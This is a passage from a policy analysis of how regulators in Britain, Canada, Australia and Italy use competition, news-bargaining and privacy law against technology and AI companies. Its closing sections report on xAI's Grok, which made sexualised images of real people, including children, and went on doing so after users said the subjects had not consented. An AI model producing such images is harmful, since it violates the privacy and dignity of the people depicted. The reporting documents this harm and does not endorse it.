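Google's stake raised the question of control more directly. Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and had a right to advise it on important business matters. The CMA learned about this right, contained in a side letter, only while looking into Amazon's investment. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA found no material influence after reading many of the companies' internal documents.

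The CMA opened its fifteen-month inquiry into OpenAI because Microsoft might have helped to secure Sam Altman's return, days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* gives particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing power. The CMA added that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

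Parliament has since changed the size tests. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but a new test lets the CMA review purchases by a company that has a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British turnover, even if the target sells very little there. Anthropic would not stay below the turnover threshold for long anyway, because its British sales are running at about $1.6 billion a year on the estimate used earlier.

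Proving control will remain difficult when investors take non-voting shares. A developer can also grow very large without a merger. Anthropic can even list its shares without the CMA's approval.

### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA intervene without waiting for a deal. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity if the company has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance there. The company must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The status lasts five years and does not imply wrongdoing, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK digital markets regime in action*.

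The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that one company. A company that breaks one can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of daily turnover for each day the breach continues. For Google's parent company, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, 10 per cent would be about $40 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models, less than a third of the CMA's 10 per cent.

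The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its results, but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

Three measures on Google search bear directly on AI:

- Since 3 June 2026 Google has been under an order to let publishers keep their search content out of its generative AI, and to explain how it uses that content (CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026)). The controls themselves were due on 3 December, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights* (2026).
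- Since 17 June it has had to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features (CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026)).
- In September the CMA (2026) proposed that people using Android phones or the Chrome browser should see a choice of search services, including AI assistants such as ChatGPT. It expected to decide by the end of the year.

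The third measure would help OpenAI at Google's expense, but it would also set conditions for OpenAI. An assistant would have to meet technical and security criteria to appear on the screen, and it would have to credit publishers clearly when it used their work. By controlling access to the screen, the CMA would influence companies it has not designated.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, argued in its March comments on the earlier version of the package that the requirements would do little to open up distribution or give rival search engines the data they need (KGI, 2026). Adding AI assistants answers part of the complaint about distribution but does nothing about data.

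The CMA has been gentler on mobile platforms. It first proposed accepting commitments from Apple and Google that it could not directly enforce. In June 2026 it proposed letting apps direct users to cheaper ways to pay outside the app stores (Young (2026), *Watchdog moves to crack Apple and Google's app store grip*). This would help AI developers that sell subscriptions through their apps. Korea and Japan have passed special laws to deal with the same issue. The CMA had still not decided on the proposal in early November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026).

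The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would make Microsoft the next company to be designated, for its business software. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the concerns include bundling and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

The CMA would find it harder to designate OpenAI or Anthropic for their models. Anthropic is now growing past the turnover threshold, but the CMA would have to show, looking at least five years ahead, that its market power is entrenched. Business customers often move work between developers' models, which suggests that it is not.

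### The growth steer and the new chair

In January 2025 the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, resigned. Ministers replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, at first temporarily and then, from February 2026, permanently. The government also issued a "steer" instructing the authority to support economic growth.

The government presented the change as part of its plan for growth. Ministers told MPs that they expected regulators to contribute to it (UK Parliament, *The Competition and Markets Authority*, 2025). When ministers chose Gurr for the permanent post, the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said the appointment would show that companies could "grow and invest with confidence" (City AM, *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair*).

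Critics thought that ministers had pushed Bokkerink out to please large companies. A parliamentary committee approved Gurr but doubted whether the CMA could still act independently. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, finds some support for these worries. The CMA had planned for 200 staff on digital markets but had 62, fewer than when the regime began. It was also opening very few merger cases. But the committee overstated one complaint when it said that the CMA had vetoed no mergers in the past year. The CMA had blocked a catering deal in January 2026 and confirmed an earlier ban on a betting deal.

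The critics had the stronger case when Gurr's appointment became permanent. Since then the CMA has imposed three binding requirements on Google and proposed to designate Microsoft, so it has not stopped regulating American technology companies. But the requirements so far are modest, and none threatens Google's main source of income. The CMA's power over Microsoft in 2023 depended on Microsoft believing that ministers would not overrule the CMA. A company facing a costly order today would have good reason to ask ministers to intervene before complying.

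### Canada's stronger Act

Canada's Competition Bureau investigates, but it must ask the Competition Tribunal, a specialist court, to order a remedy. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to make remedies easier to obtain. The Tribunal must now presume that a merger is harmful if it raises market concentration beyond set limits, unless the companies prove otherwise. Sales into Canada from abroad now count towards the threshold above which companies must notify the Bureau of a deal. The Bureau has three years, instead of one, to challenge deals that companies did not notify it about. The amendments let private parties bring more kinds of cases from June 2025, so a Canadian start-up might take a foreign AI company to the Tribunal even if the Bureau did not.

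The Bureau's largest technology case is about advertising. In November 2024 it asked the Tribunal to make Google sell two of the tools that publishers and advertisers use to buy and sell advertising space on websites. It also asked for a penalty, which could reach 3 per cent of Google's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on 2025 figures. Google challenged the penalty as unconstitutional.

The case is little evidence of what Canada could achieve alone, because the US Justice Department brought a similar case first and won a ruling in April 2025 that Google had broken the law. If an American court makes Google sell a tool, Canada gets much the same result without an order of its own. If the court does not, the Tribunal would have to decide whether to break up an American company's worldwide business on behalf of a country that supplies a few per cent of its sales. The CMA made Meta sell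 Giphy, but Giphy was tiny by comparison.

The Bureau published a discussion paper on AI in March 2024, asking how control of data, chips and computing power might affect competition. It published a summary of the responses in January 2025. A study like this can help prepare a case, but it places no duty on anyone.

### Could a remedy carry a safety condition?

Competition law can apply to the purchase of an AI company, the terms on which a dominant company deals with publishers and rivals, and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). It is much less useful to a government that wants a model tested for its ability to help make weapons.

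A British merger remedy has to address the loss of competition that the CMA has found, or the harm that follows from it. The CMA could not require a buyer to test its models as a condition of approving a deal just because testing is a good idea. It might have grounds to intervene if two developers competed on safety and their merger would end that competition. Even then, it would probably block the deal or require the companies to sell part of the business, because authorities dislike spending years supervising promises about behaviour.

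Ministers have more freedom. Under the Enterprise Act 2002 they can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds, and with Parliament's approval they can add to the list of grounds. They added financial stability during the 2008 banking crisis and, in 2020, the ability to deal with public health emergencies. They could add AI safety too, and then openly attach safety conditions to a deal. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 already lets them impose conditions on acquisitions that threaten national security, and those conditions might include protecting a model from theft.

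Conduct requirements do not need a deal, but they must be of a type listed in the 2024 Act and must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA could probably require a designated company to tell users about a product's known risks, but an order to test a model for dangerous capabilities would be much harder to defend in court. The proposed choice screens are more promising because the plan already includes security criteria. But the CMA could not make those criteria very strict, because keeping out most AI assistants would defeat the purpose of giving people a choice.

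The CMA has come closest to regulating product safety through consumer law, which it also enforces. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, in Britain on 24 November 2026. It had told the CMA about its plans several weeks earlier, and it made its terms and conditions fairer after they talked. The CMA says suppliers of such agents must make customers' safety and security central to their design, and must explain the risks of giving an agent more freedom. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

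Meta gave up little, and the CMA has not said which terms Meta changed. Other companies have been less forthcoming. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the CMA and three other regulators wrote to ministers in November that engagement had not been "consistently early or open". Still, this method covers products that merger control and market status do not. A developer that falsely advertised its agent as thoroughly tested would risk a large fine. But consumer law would not protect someone harmed by a stranger's misuse of the same agent, and it largely excludes the business customers that supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

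A competition authority could also help with safety by allowing developers to cooperate. If the main developers agreed among themselves to delay a dangerous model, they might break the law against cartels. In 2023 the CMA published guidance on how competitors can cooperate on environmental goals, and offered to review their plans informally. It could do the same for safety testing and delays. Developers could still be liable under American antitrust law, so they would be legally safer if a government ordered the delay.

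## When a company removes the regulated feature: news laws in Australia and Canada

A company can escape a national rule without leaving the country if it can remove the feature the rule covers. Meta has done this twice to avoid paying for news. In Australia it took news off Facebook for eight days in February 2021, and the government softened the law. In Canada it blocked news in August 2023 and was still blocking it at the start of December 2026. Australia has since passed a law under which platforms can't save money by removing news.

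### The bargaining problem

Newspapers used to depend largely on advertising revenue. Most advertising then moved online, where Google and Facebook took the biggest share. Many people also came to reach newspapers' websites through these two companies. In 2019 Australia's competition authority found that this had left publishers in a weak bargaining position. If one newspaper kept its articles off Google, it would lose many of its readers, while Google's users would read about the same events elsewhere. No newspaper could hold out for payment on its own, even if news as a whole was worth a lot to Google.

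Critics replied that the platforms were helping publishers, since links send readers to newspapers for free and publishers work hard to get more links. That is a fair point, but it doesn't contradict the authority's finding, because a publisher can gain from every link and still be too weak to claim a share of what the platform earns.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, enacted in 2021, tried to correct the imbalance with final-offer arbitration. If a publisher and a platform cannot agree on a price, each submits one figure and a panel picks between them. Ordinary arbitrators often split the difference, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. Suppose the panel thinks a newspaper's content is worth A$22 million a year to Google (the figures are invented). If the newspaper asks for A$30 million and Google offers A$10 million, the panel picks the newspaper's figure because it is closer.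 Google would have won by offering A$16 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate offers, and they will often settle before the panel meets.

However, the code applied only to platforms that the treasurer had formally designated, and it covered only the news they made available. A platform that carried no news would have nothing to arbitrate.

### Eight days in February 2021

In August 2020 Facebook threatened to stop Australians from sharing news, and in January 2021 Google threatened to close its search engine in Australia. Microsoft offered Bing as a replacement. By mid-February Google had changed course and was signing deals with the country's largest media companies, including Seven West Media, Nine and News Corp.

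The lower house of parliament passed the bill on Wednesday 17 February. Early the next morning, Australian time, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news, and stopped people everywhere from sharing Australian news. It also blocked the pages of the weather bureau, health departments, emergency services and charities, just before Australia began vaccinating people against Covid-19. Facebook blamed the bill's broad definition of news and restored those pages before it restored news. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, called the company's actions "as arrogant as they were disappointing".

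Over the following days the government stopped its advertising on Facebook, and the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg. They announced an agreement on Tuesday 23 February. The Senate passed an amended bill on Wednesday, the lower house accepted it on Thursday, and Facebook began restoring news on Friday.

The amendments made four changes:

- Before designating a platform, the treasurer had to consider whether it already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through deals with publishers.
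- The treasurer had to give the platform a month's notice.
- The two sides had to try mediation before arbitration.
- A platform could pay publishers different amounts without breaking the code's ban on discrimination.

The first change let a platform avoid designation by signing enough deals of its own choosing. The second gave the platform time to remove news if the treasurer designated the platform anyway.

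At first this looked like a good bargain for Australia. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals in the code's first year. The contracts are secret, but by outside estimates they were worth about A$200 million a year in total. Several publishers hired more journalists. But Facebook refused to deal with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, an academic news site. Neither could force Facebook to negotiate because the treasurer had not designated the company under the code.

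The threat of designation worked only while Meta preferred paying for news to removing it. In March 2024 the company announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. By then it had blocked news in Canada for seven months and lost few users there. The Australian government never designated Meta. If it had, the company could have removed news again, and publishers would have lost both Meta's payments and the readers it sent them.

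### Canada's Online News Act

Canada passed its own law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Under the Act, a platform makes news available if it reproduces an article or helps people reach it by any means, including by linking to it. The government chose this definition because Google and Facebook mostly link to news, so a law that covered only copied text would have missed most of their use of it. But the definition also meant that Meta could owe money because a user had posted a link. Google objected that its liability would have no upper limit.

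The Canadian law was also harder to avoid by signing a few deals. It applied automatically to platforms above a certain size, without a minister having to designate them. A platform could escape arbitration only if the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, accepted that its agreements with publishers were fair and broad enough. In September 2023 the government estimated that its draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

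Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram around the start of August 2023, without waiting for the rules. It told CTV News, in *'Meta took a bad decision'*, that removing news was the only way it could reasonably comply. This was legal, and Pablo Rodriguez, the minister responsible for the bill, had described removing news as a business choice.

Google threatened to do the same but kept negotiating. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, Google used the threat to push for changes while Meta walked away. Google wanted a limit on its liability and a single organisation to bargain with, and it got both in November 2023, three weeks before the Act took effect. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a fund for news businesses. Media in Canada's *CRTC issues first decision under the Online News Act* reports that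 in October 2024 the CRTC exempted Google from the Act's bargaining rules for five years and gave it 60 days to make the first payment.

### Why Google paid and Meta did not

A search engine that removes news risks losing users. Somebody who searches for an election result or a nearby wildfire and finds no news will probably try Bing, and may keep using it. Google tried hiding news from a small share of Canadian users for five weeks in early 2023 and never extended the block to everyone.

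A social media feed is different because other posts take the place of the missing news. On Australian Facebook, fewer than 1 per cent of posts link to an Australian news site, and Meta had been losing interest in news for years before either law. Nine months after it blocked news in Canada, its user numbers there had barely changed.

The stay-or-leave test used earlier has to change when a company can remove a single feature. If F is the yearly profit that the company would lose by removing the feature, and C and E are again the costs of compliance and precedent, the company will keep the feature only if

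F > C + E

When a company can remove the regulated feature, the value of the whole market no longer matters, because the company keeps most of it either way. Meta earned billions of dollars a year in Canada, but the government was effectively threatening only its profit from news links, which was close to zero, so even C$62 million was too much to ask. News links were probably worth a lot to Google, and the fixed payment made complying less expensive both in Canada and elsewhere. Google owed C$100 million instead of an open-ended sum, and any country that copied the deal would presumably copy the limit too.

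This also casts doubt on final-offer arbitration as a cure for weak bargaining power, because arbitration can set a fair price only if the buyer cannot refuse to buy. Meta's news block in Canada supports the publishers' claim that they need the platform much more than it needs them. For the same reason, a law that let Meta decline to buy was never likely to get much money from the company.

### Canada three years later

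According to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the culture minister, the fund distributed more than C$96 million from Google's first-year payment to 459 news businesses, and in January 2026 it received C$102 million for the second year. Google is the only platform that the CRTC regulates under the Act.

It is less clear whether publishers are better off. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) describes an independent auditor's report on the first year of spending, published by the CRTC in October 2026. Some recipients complained that they "made more money before the removal of news on some social media platforms". Geist also cites reporting that the fund paid out C$60 million before anybody had verified the claims, and is now trying to recover some of it. The recipients' complaints suggest that Google's C$100 million did not make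 up for Meta's block at some outlets, though they do not show that publishers lost money overall. Outlets that received nothing from the fund may have done worse.

The government has meanwhile turned to public money. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a persistent critic of the Act, counts about C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 budget. This support includes roughly half a billion dollars in tax credits for employing journalists, which broadcasters can now claim too, and permanently doubles the funding of a programme that pays for local reporting. Geist concludes that Canada has largely abandoned its policy of making large technology companies pay. This slightly overstates the change for news, since Google must keep paying until 2029 and much of the C$1.5 billion is for film, television and the public broadcaster. But taxpayers are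 now covering costs that the Act was supposed to pass to the platforms.

Meta's block is also incomplete. In *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, a post on a Canadian media policy blog, howardalaw (2026) complains that some smaller outlets still post Canadian Press news agency stories on Meta's platforms every day. A group of local television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, because their news has remained available on Facebook and Instagram since the Act took effect. According to Canadian Heritage, Meta did not respond to the application and had earlier told the group that the Act did not apply to it. The CRTC had not ruled by late November 2026. If the stations win, Meta will have to pay for the news that gets through or block it more thoroughly, and its record suggests it would block.

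### The talks between Ottawa and Meta

By 2026 the Canadian government wanted news back on Facebook, which gave Meta something to bargain with. In January, The Logic (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that officials were discussing changes with the company, although the minister's office said it had no intention of changing the Act or its regulations. A spokeswoman for the minister later confirmed to the Western Standard that early talks had begun, and Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban* quotes the minister's office as open to a deal.

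Canadian Heritage's April note records that Meta might take part in the Act's system if it got an exemption and legal clarity about using news in its AI products. In early November, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that she hoped to restore news by the end of the year and expected trade talks with the United States to settle the matter. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) thinks she was putting pressure on Ottawa by saying this publicly, which seems likely.

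The only source for the detailed terms is an anonymous official who spoke to Politico later that month. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) summarises the official's account. The official said Meta had offered to stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the organisation that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Act. The official also said the two sides were close to agreement in August, when Canada ended the wider trade talks. The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the possible deal.

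If the report is right, Canada would get very little for giving up its claim on Meta. As howardalaw reads it, Meta would owe publishers nothing under the Act and would pay only for AI licensing deals it wanted anyway, with outlets it chose. Part of this reading is supported by the official note, which says Meta is interested in licensing Canadian news for its AI products. Publishers that depended on Facebook for readers would still benefit. But Google, whose deal expires in 2029, would have a strong argument for paying less.

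On 2 December Unifor, a large Canadian trade union whose members include media workers, asked Miller in a letter to reject any deal without fair compensation. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor argues that anything below Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. Neither side had announced an agreement at that point.

### Australia's second attempt

On 20 August 2026, Australia passed the News Bargaining Incentive, which charges large platforms a percentage of their local advertising revenue whether or not they carry news. The charge is reduced if they pay Australian publishers. According to an Australian Government statement, the law closes the loophole that let platforms avoid the 2021 code by withdrawing news.

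The rate is 2.75 per cent. The government proposed 2.25 per cent in April, raised it to 2.5 per cent in early August and raised it again on the day the bill passed, according to CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). Some news reports, including Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026), gave the earlier figure of 2.5 per cent. The opposition proposed the last increase, at least according to *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, a statement by opposition senator Sarah Henderson. Meta therefore had little hope that waiting for a change of government would bring a friendlier one.

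The law covers corporate groups with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. They must also run a social media service with over 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with over 10 million. Stan names Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn as the companies in scope. The law firm JWS (2026) explains how a company can reduce the charge:

- Each dollar it pays to a small or medium-sized news business takes two dollars off the charge, and each dollar it pays to a larger one takes off A$1.50.
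- It must pay at least eight separate news groups to get any reduction.

According to CCIA, the law also lets deals with any single news group account for no more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$2 billion in local advertising revenue would face a charge of A$55 million. Payments to any one news group could reduce that charge by at most A$13.75 million, a limit the platform would reach by paying a large publisher about A$9.2 million. The table shows what different choices would cost.

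| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals and keeps news | A$0 | A$55m | A$55m |
| Signs no deals and removes news | A$0 | A$55m | A$55m, plus any lost business |
| Pays three large publishers A$9.2m each | A$27.5m | A$55m | A$82.5m |
| Pays the same three, and five small ones A$1.4m each | A$34.4m | A$0 | A$34.4m |
| Pays eight small ones A$3.4m each | A$27.5m | A$0 | A$27.5m |

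Paying only the three largest publishers is the worst choice, because the platform gets no reduction in the charge without five more deals. If it adds five small deals, it saves more than A$20 million compared with paying the charge. The saving is probably larger after tax. The Australian Taxation Office's guide, *News bargaining incentive*, says that companies cannot deduct the charge from their taxable income, whereas payments to publishers would normally count as a business expense. At Australia's 30 per cent company tax rate, A$34.4 million in deals would cost about A$24 million after tax.

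A platform that removed news owed nothing under the old code, but would now still owe A$55 million. When a journalist asked at a press conference what would happen if platforms walked away, the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said they would "actually have to pay more", according to the Australian Government transcript.

Leaving Australia altogether would stop the charge in future years, but the platform would give up A$2 billion in revenue to save at most A$55 million. Any platform that keeps more than 2.75 cents of each advertising dollar as profit would do better to stay, unless it expected many other countries to copy the law. Leaving now might not cancel the first year's charge, because the law applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which ended before parliament passed it.

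### What companies can still do

CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, responded by calling on Australia to repeal the law and on American officials to prepare trade measures. It argues that the charge discriminates against American companies and has no real connection to news, because a platform owes it even if it carries no news. It also says the reductions break Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which prohibits making an advantage conditional on buying local content.

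The complaint about news has some merit. In Treasury Ministers (2026), Mulino explains that the government limited the charge to advertising revenue to target the part of the business that uses news. But a platform with no news would pay the same rate. The government can't easily fix this, because an exemption for platforms without news would bring back the loophole. As for the complaint about discrimination, the thresholds apply to companies from any country and cover TikTok, whose owner is Chinese, but three of the four companies in scope are American.

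A platform could also reduce the charge less visibly, by earning more from subscriptions, which the law does not count, and less from advertising. The original plan to charge all local revenue would have prevented this. The law lets the tax authorities cancel the benefit of schemes designed mainly to avoid the charge, but a company that moves customers to paid subscriptions could plausibly give an ordinary business reason.

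The law also does not guarantee that Australians will see news on Facebook, only that newsrooms will receive money. Payments that support a publisher's journalism count even if none of its articles appear on the platform, so Meta could sign its eight deals and still block news. Blocking news would save Meta nothing, but the government could not stop it. If a company chooses to pay the charge, the government passes the money to news businesses, mainly according to how many journalists they employ. UTS (2026) describes this way of sharing the money as entirely new.

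The two countries' laws also differ in how much companies must pay. Canadian Heritage puts online advertising revenue in Canada at C$18.4 billion in 2024 and says Google and Facebook received nearly 75 per cent of it, or up to C$13.8 billion. If Canada's definitions roughly match Australia's, a charge of 2.75 per cent would come to as much as C$380 million a year. The companies could eliminate the charge by making about C$250 million in deals with larger publishers, which is two and a half times what Google pays now.

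### An equivalent for AI

The Australian law does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), and JWS explains that it excludes any search service that relies mainly on large language models. Google's search engine remains covered despite its AI summaries, because the exclusion does not apply to a service that uses a model only to summarise or interpret results. If people move from search engines to chatbots, the law will raise less money. Removing the exclusion would not be enough to make up the lost money, since most AI developers earn little from advertising.

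Governments drafting AI rules face the same choice between regulating a feature and charging companies based on their revenue. If a rule requires safeguards on AI image generation, a developer can turn it off in that country and keep selling everything else. Sometimes that is a good result. Australia, for example, was glad to lose the "nudify" services that left in 2025. A rule tied to a feature fails when the government wants people to keep the feature in a safer form, or wants something in return for it, as Australia and Canada did with news.

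An Australian-style law for AI would charge developers a percentage of all their revenue in the country, including subscriptions, business contracts and sales through partners. Switching off a feature would lower the charge only if it also lowered sales. The law would reduce the charge for developers that let independent evaluators test their models, reported serious incidents or met other safety conditions. If Australia supplies about 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales, as estimated earlier, the company earns about $810 million a year there, and a 2.75 per cent charge would be about $22 million.

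The reductions in a safety law would need a different design from Australia's, which reward platforms for spending because the aim is to get money to publishers. Rewarding AI developers for spending would reward expensive testing even if it was poor. It would be better to take a fixed amount off the charge for each test that met a public standard. If a developer preferred to pay the full charge, the money could go to a government testing body, though that body could then examine only the public version of the model.

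A developer would accept a condition only if complying cost less than the charge it avoided, so a $22 million charge might persuade it to do testing and reporting but not to make a change that worsened the model. On the earlier figures, delaying a new model worldwide for a month would cost Anthropic about $340 million. For the company to accept that delay, Australia would have to charge more than 40 per cent of its local revenue, which would take most of its Australian profit.

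A rich developer could also pay the charge and ignore the conditions. That is tolerable when the breach is a late incident report, but not when the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. For such a model, the government would need the power to stop sales until the developer had fixed the problem, and would have to be willing to go without the model in the meantime.

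## When AI services are blocked, suspended or held back

Several governments have shut off an AI service to make its developer change it. Italy did this to OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did it to xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. Britain, Canada and the EU investigated Grok but left it running.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order took effect immediately, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that the authority also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI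 offered it only to users over 13.

Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) points out that the order did not forbid ChatGPT itself. But a chatbot can hardly serve people without handling their accounts and messages, so OpenAI closed the service in Italy. On 3 April it asked the Garante for a meeting, and the two met two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, which its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists with their deadlines. The table combines some of them.

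| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | Whom it had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains models on personal data | 30 April | Everyone whose data it used |
| Let people object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or erased | 30 April | At least people connecting from Italy |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | No limit stated |
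| Show users a privacy notice, and ask their age to keep minors out | 30 April | Users connecting from Italy |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | The Italian public |
| Submit a plan for proper age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | No limit stated |

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the conditions due by 30 April. None of the nine conditions it set required OpenAI to retrain its model, and the company could apply most of them only in Italy. At first, OpenAI could check users' ages simply by asking how old they were.

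ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks. OpenAI had published the notice Italy's regulator had demanded and given users throughout Europe the right to object, according to iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy?*. OpenAI probably extended this right beyond Italy because every other EU country applies the same data protection law, and any of their regulators could have made the same demand next.

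The Garante's later attempt to punish OpenAI failed. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and without telling people enough about it (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). OpenAI earned that much revenue about every ten hours in 2025. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, along with an order to run another awareness campaign (PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

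The Court of Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's decision against OpenAI on jurisdiction alone, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The GDPR normally assigns cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where the company has its main European office. A regulator in Britain or Japan is not bound by this rule, though it would still have to collect any fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian decision the only final one under the GDPR to deal with generative AI, so the annulment leaves Europe with none.

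### Three countries block Grok

In late December 2025 xAI added a button to X, Musk's social network, that let users edit any picture there, including other people's. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

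Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, on 10 and 11 January 2026 respectively (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). On 14 January, X announced restrictions on Grok's images. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block on 21 January (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*).

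Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, once X had confirmed that it had added more safeguards. Indonesia received similar assurances and lifted its block on 1 February, after about three weeks (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). An Indonesian official said the ministry would keep checking Grok and might suspend it again (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)).

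The effect of the blocks is hard to judge. The Philippine block came too late to have caused the changes X announced on 14 January. The other two came early enough to have contributed, but Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced his on 14 January. Thirty-five American state attorneys general also wrote to xAI about the images. The company would have had good reason to act even if no Asian country had blocked Grok. American pressure has continued, and two states sued Musk's companies on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

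### What xAI changed, and where

X's statement of 14 January contained one worldwide restriction and one local one (both quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). For all users, X stopped the Grok account, which replies to users' posts, from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X also limited image creation to paying subscribers.

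Grok's public output of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen by mid-January. AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, found such images made up more than half of a sample of Grok's images from late December, but close to 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Much of the fall therefore seems to have come before X's announcement or on the same day.

Grok was still making such images in private. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave it photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions (The Independent, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*). Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. In many cases the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same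 or nearly the same requests, so xAI could presumably have made Grok refuse them too.

These results do not prove that X broke its promise, because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, some of what Grok made may have been legal, and no tests were run in Malaysia or Indonesia. But X did not say which countries its geoblock covered, so outsiders could not easily check it. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that AI Forensics also found Grok producing sexualised images of people after the restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the service.

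X's local restriction commits it to blocking the kinds of image that each country's law bans, so a parliament that bans one doesn't have to persuade the company to change Grok for everyone. But a country that has not yet passed such a law gets only the worldwide restriction. In Britain it was already illegal to share intimate images without consent, and it became illegal to create them on 6 February, three weeks after X's announcement.

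### Three investigations without a block

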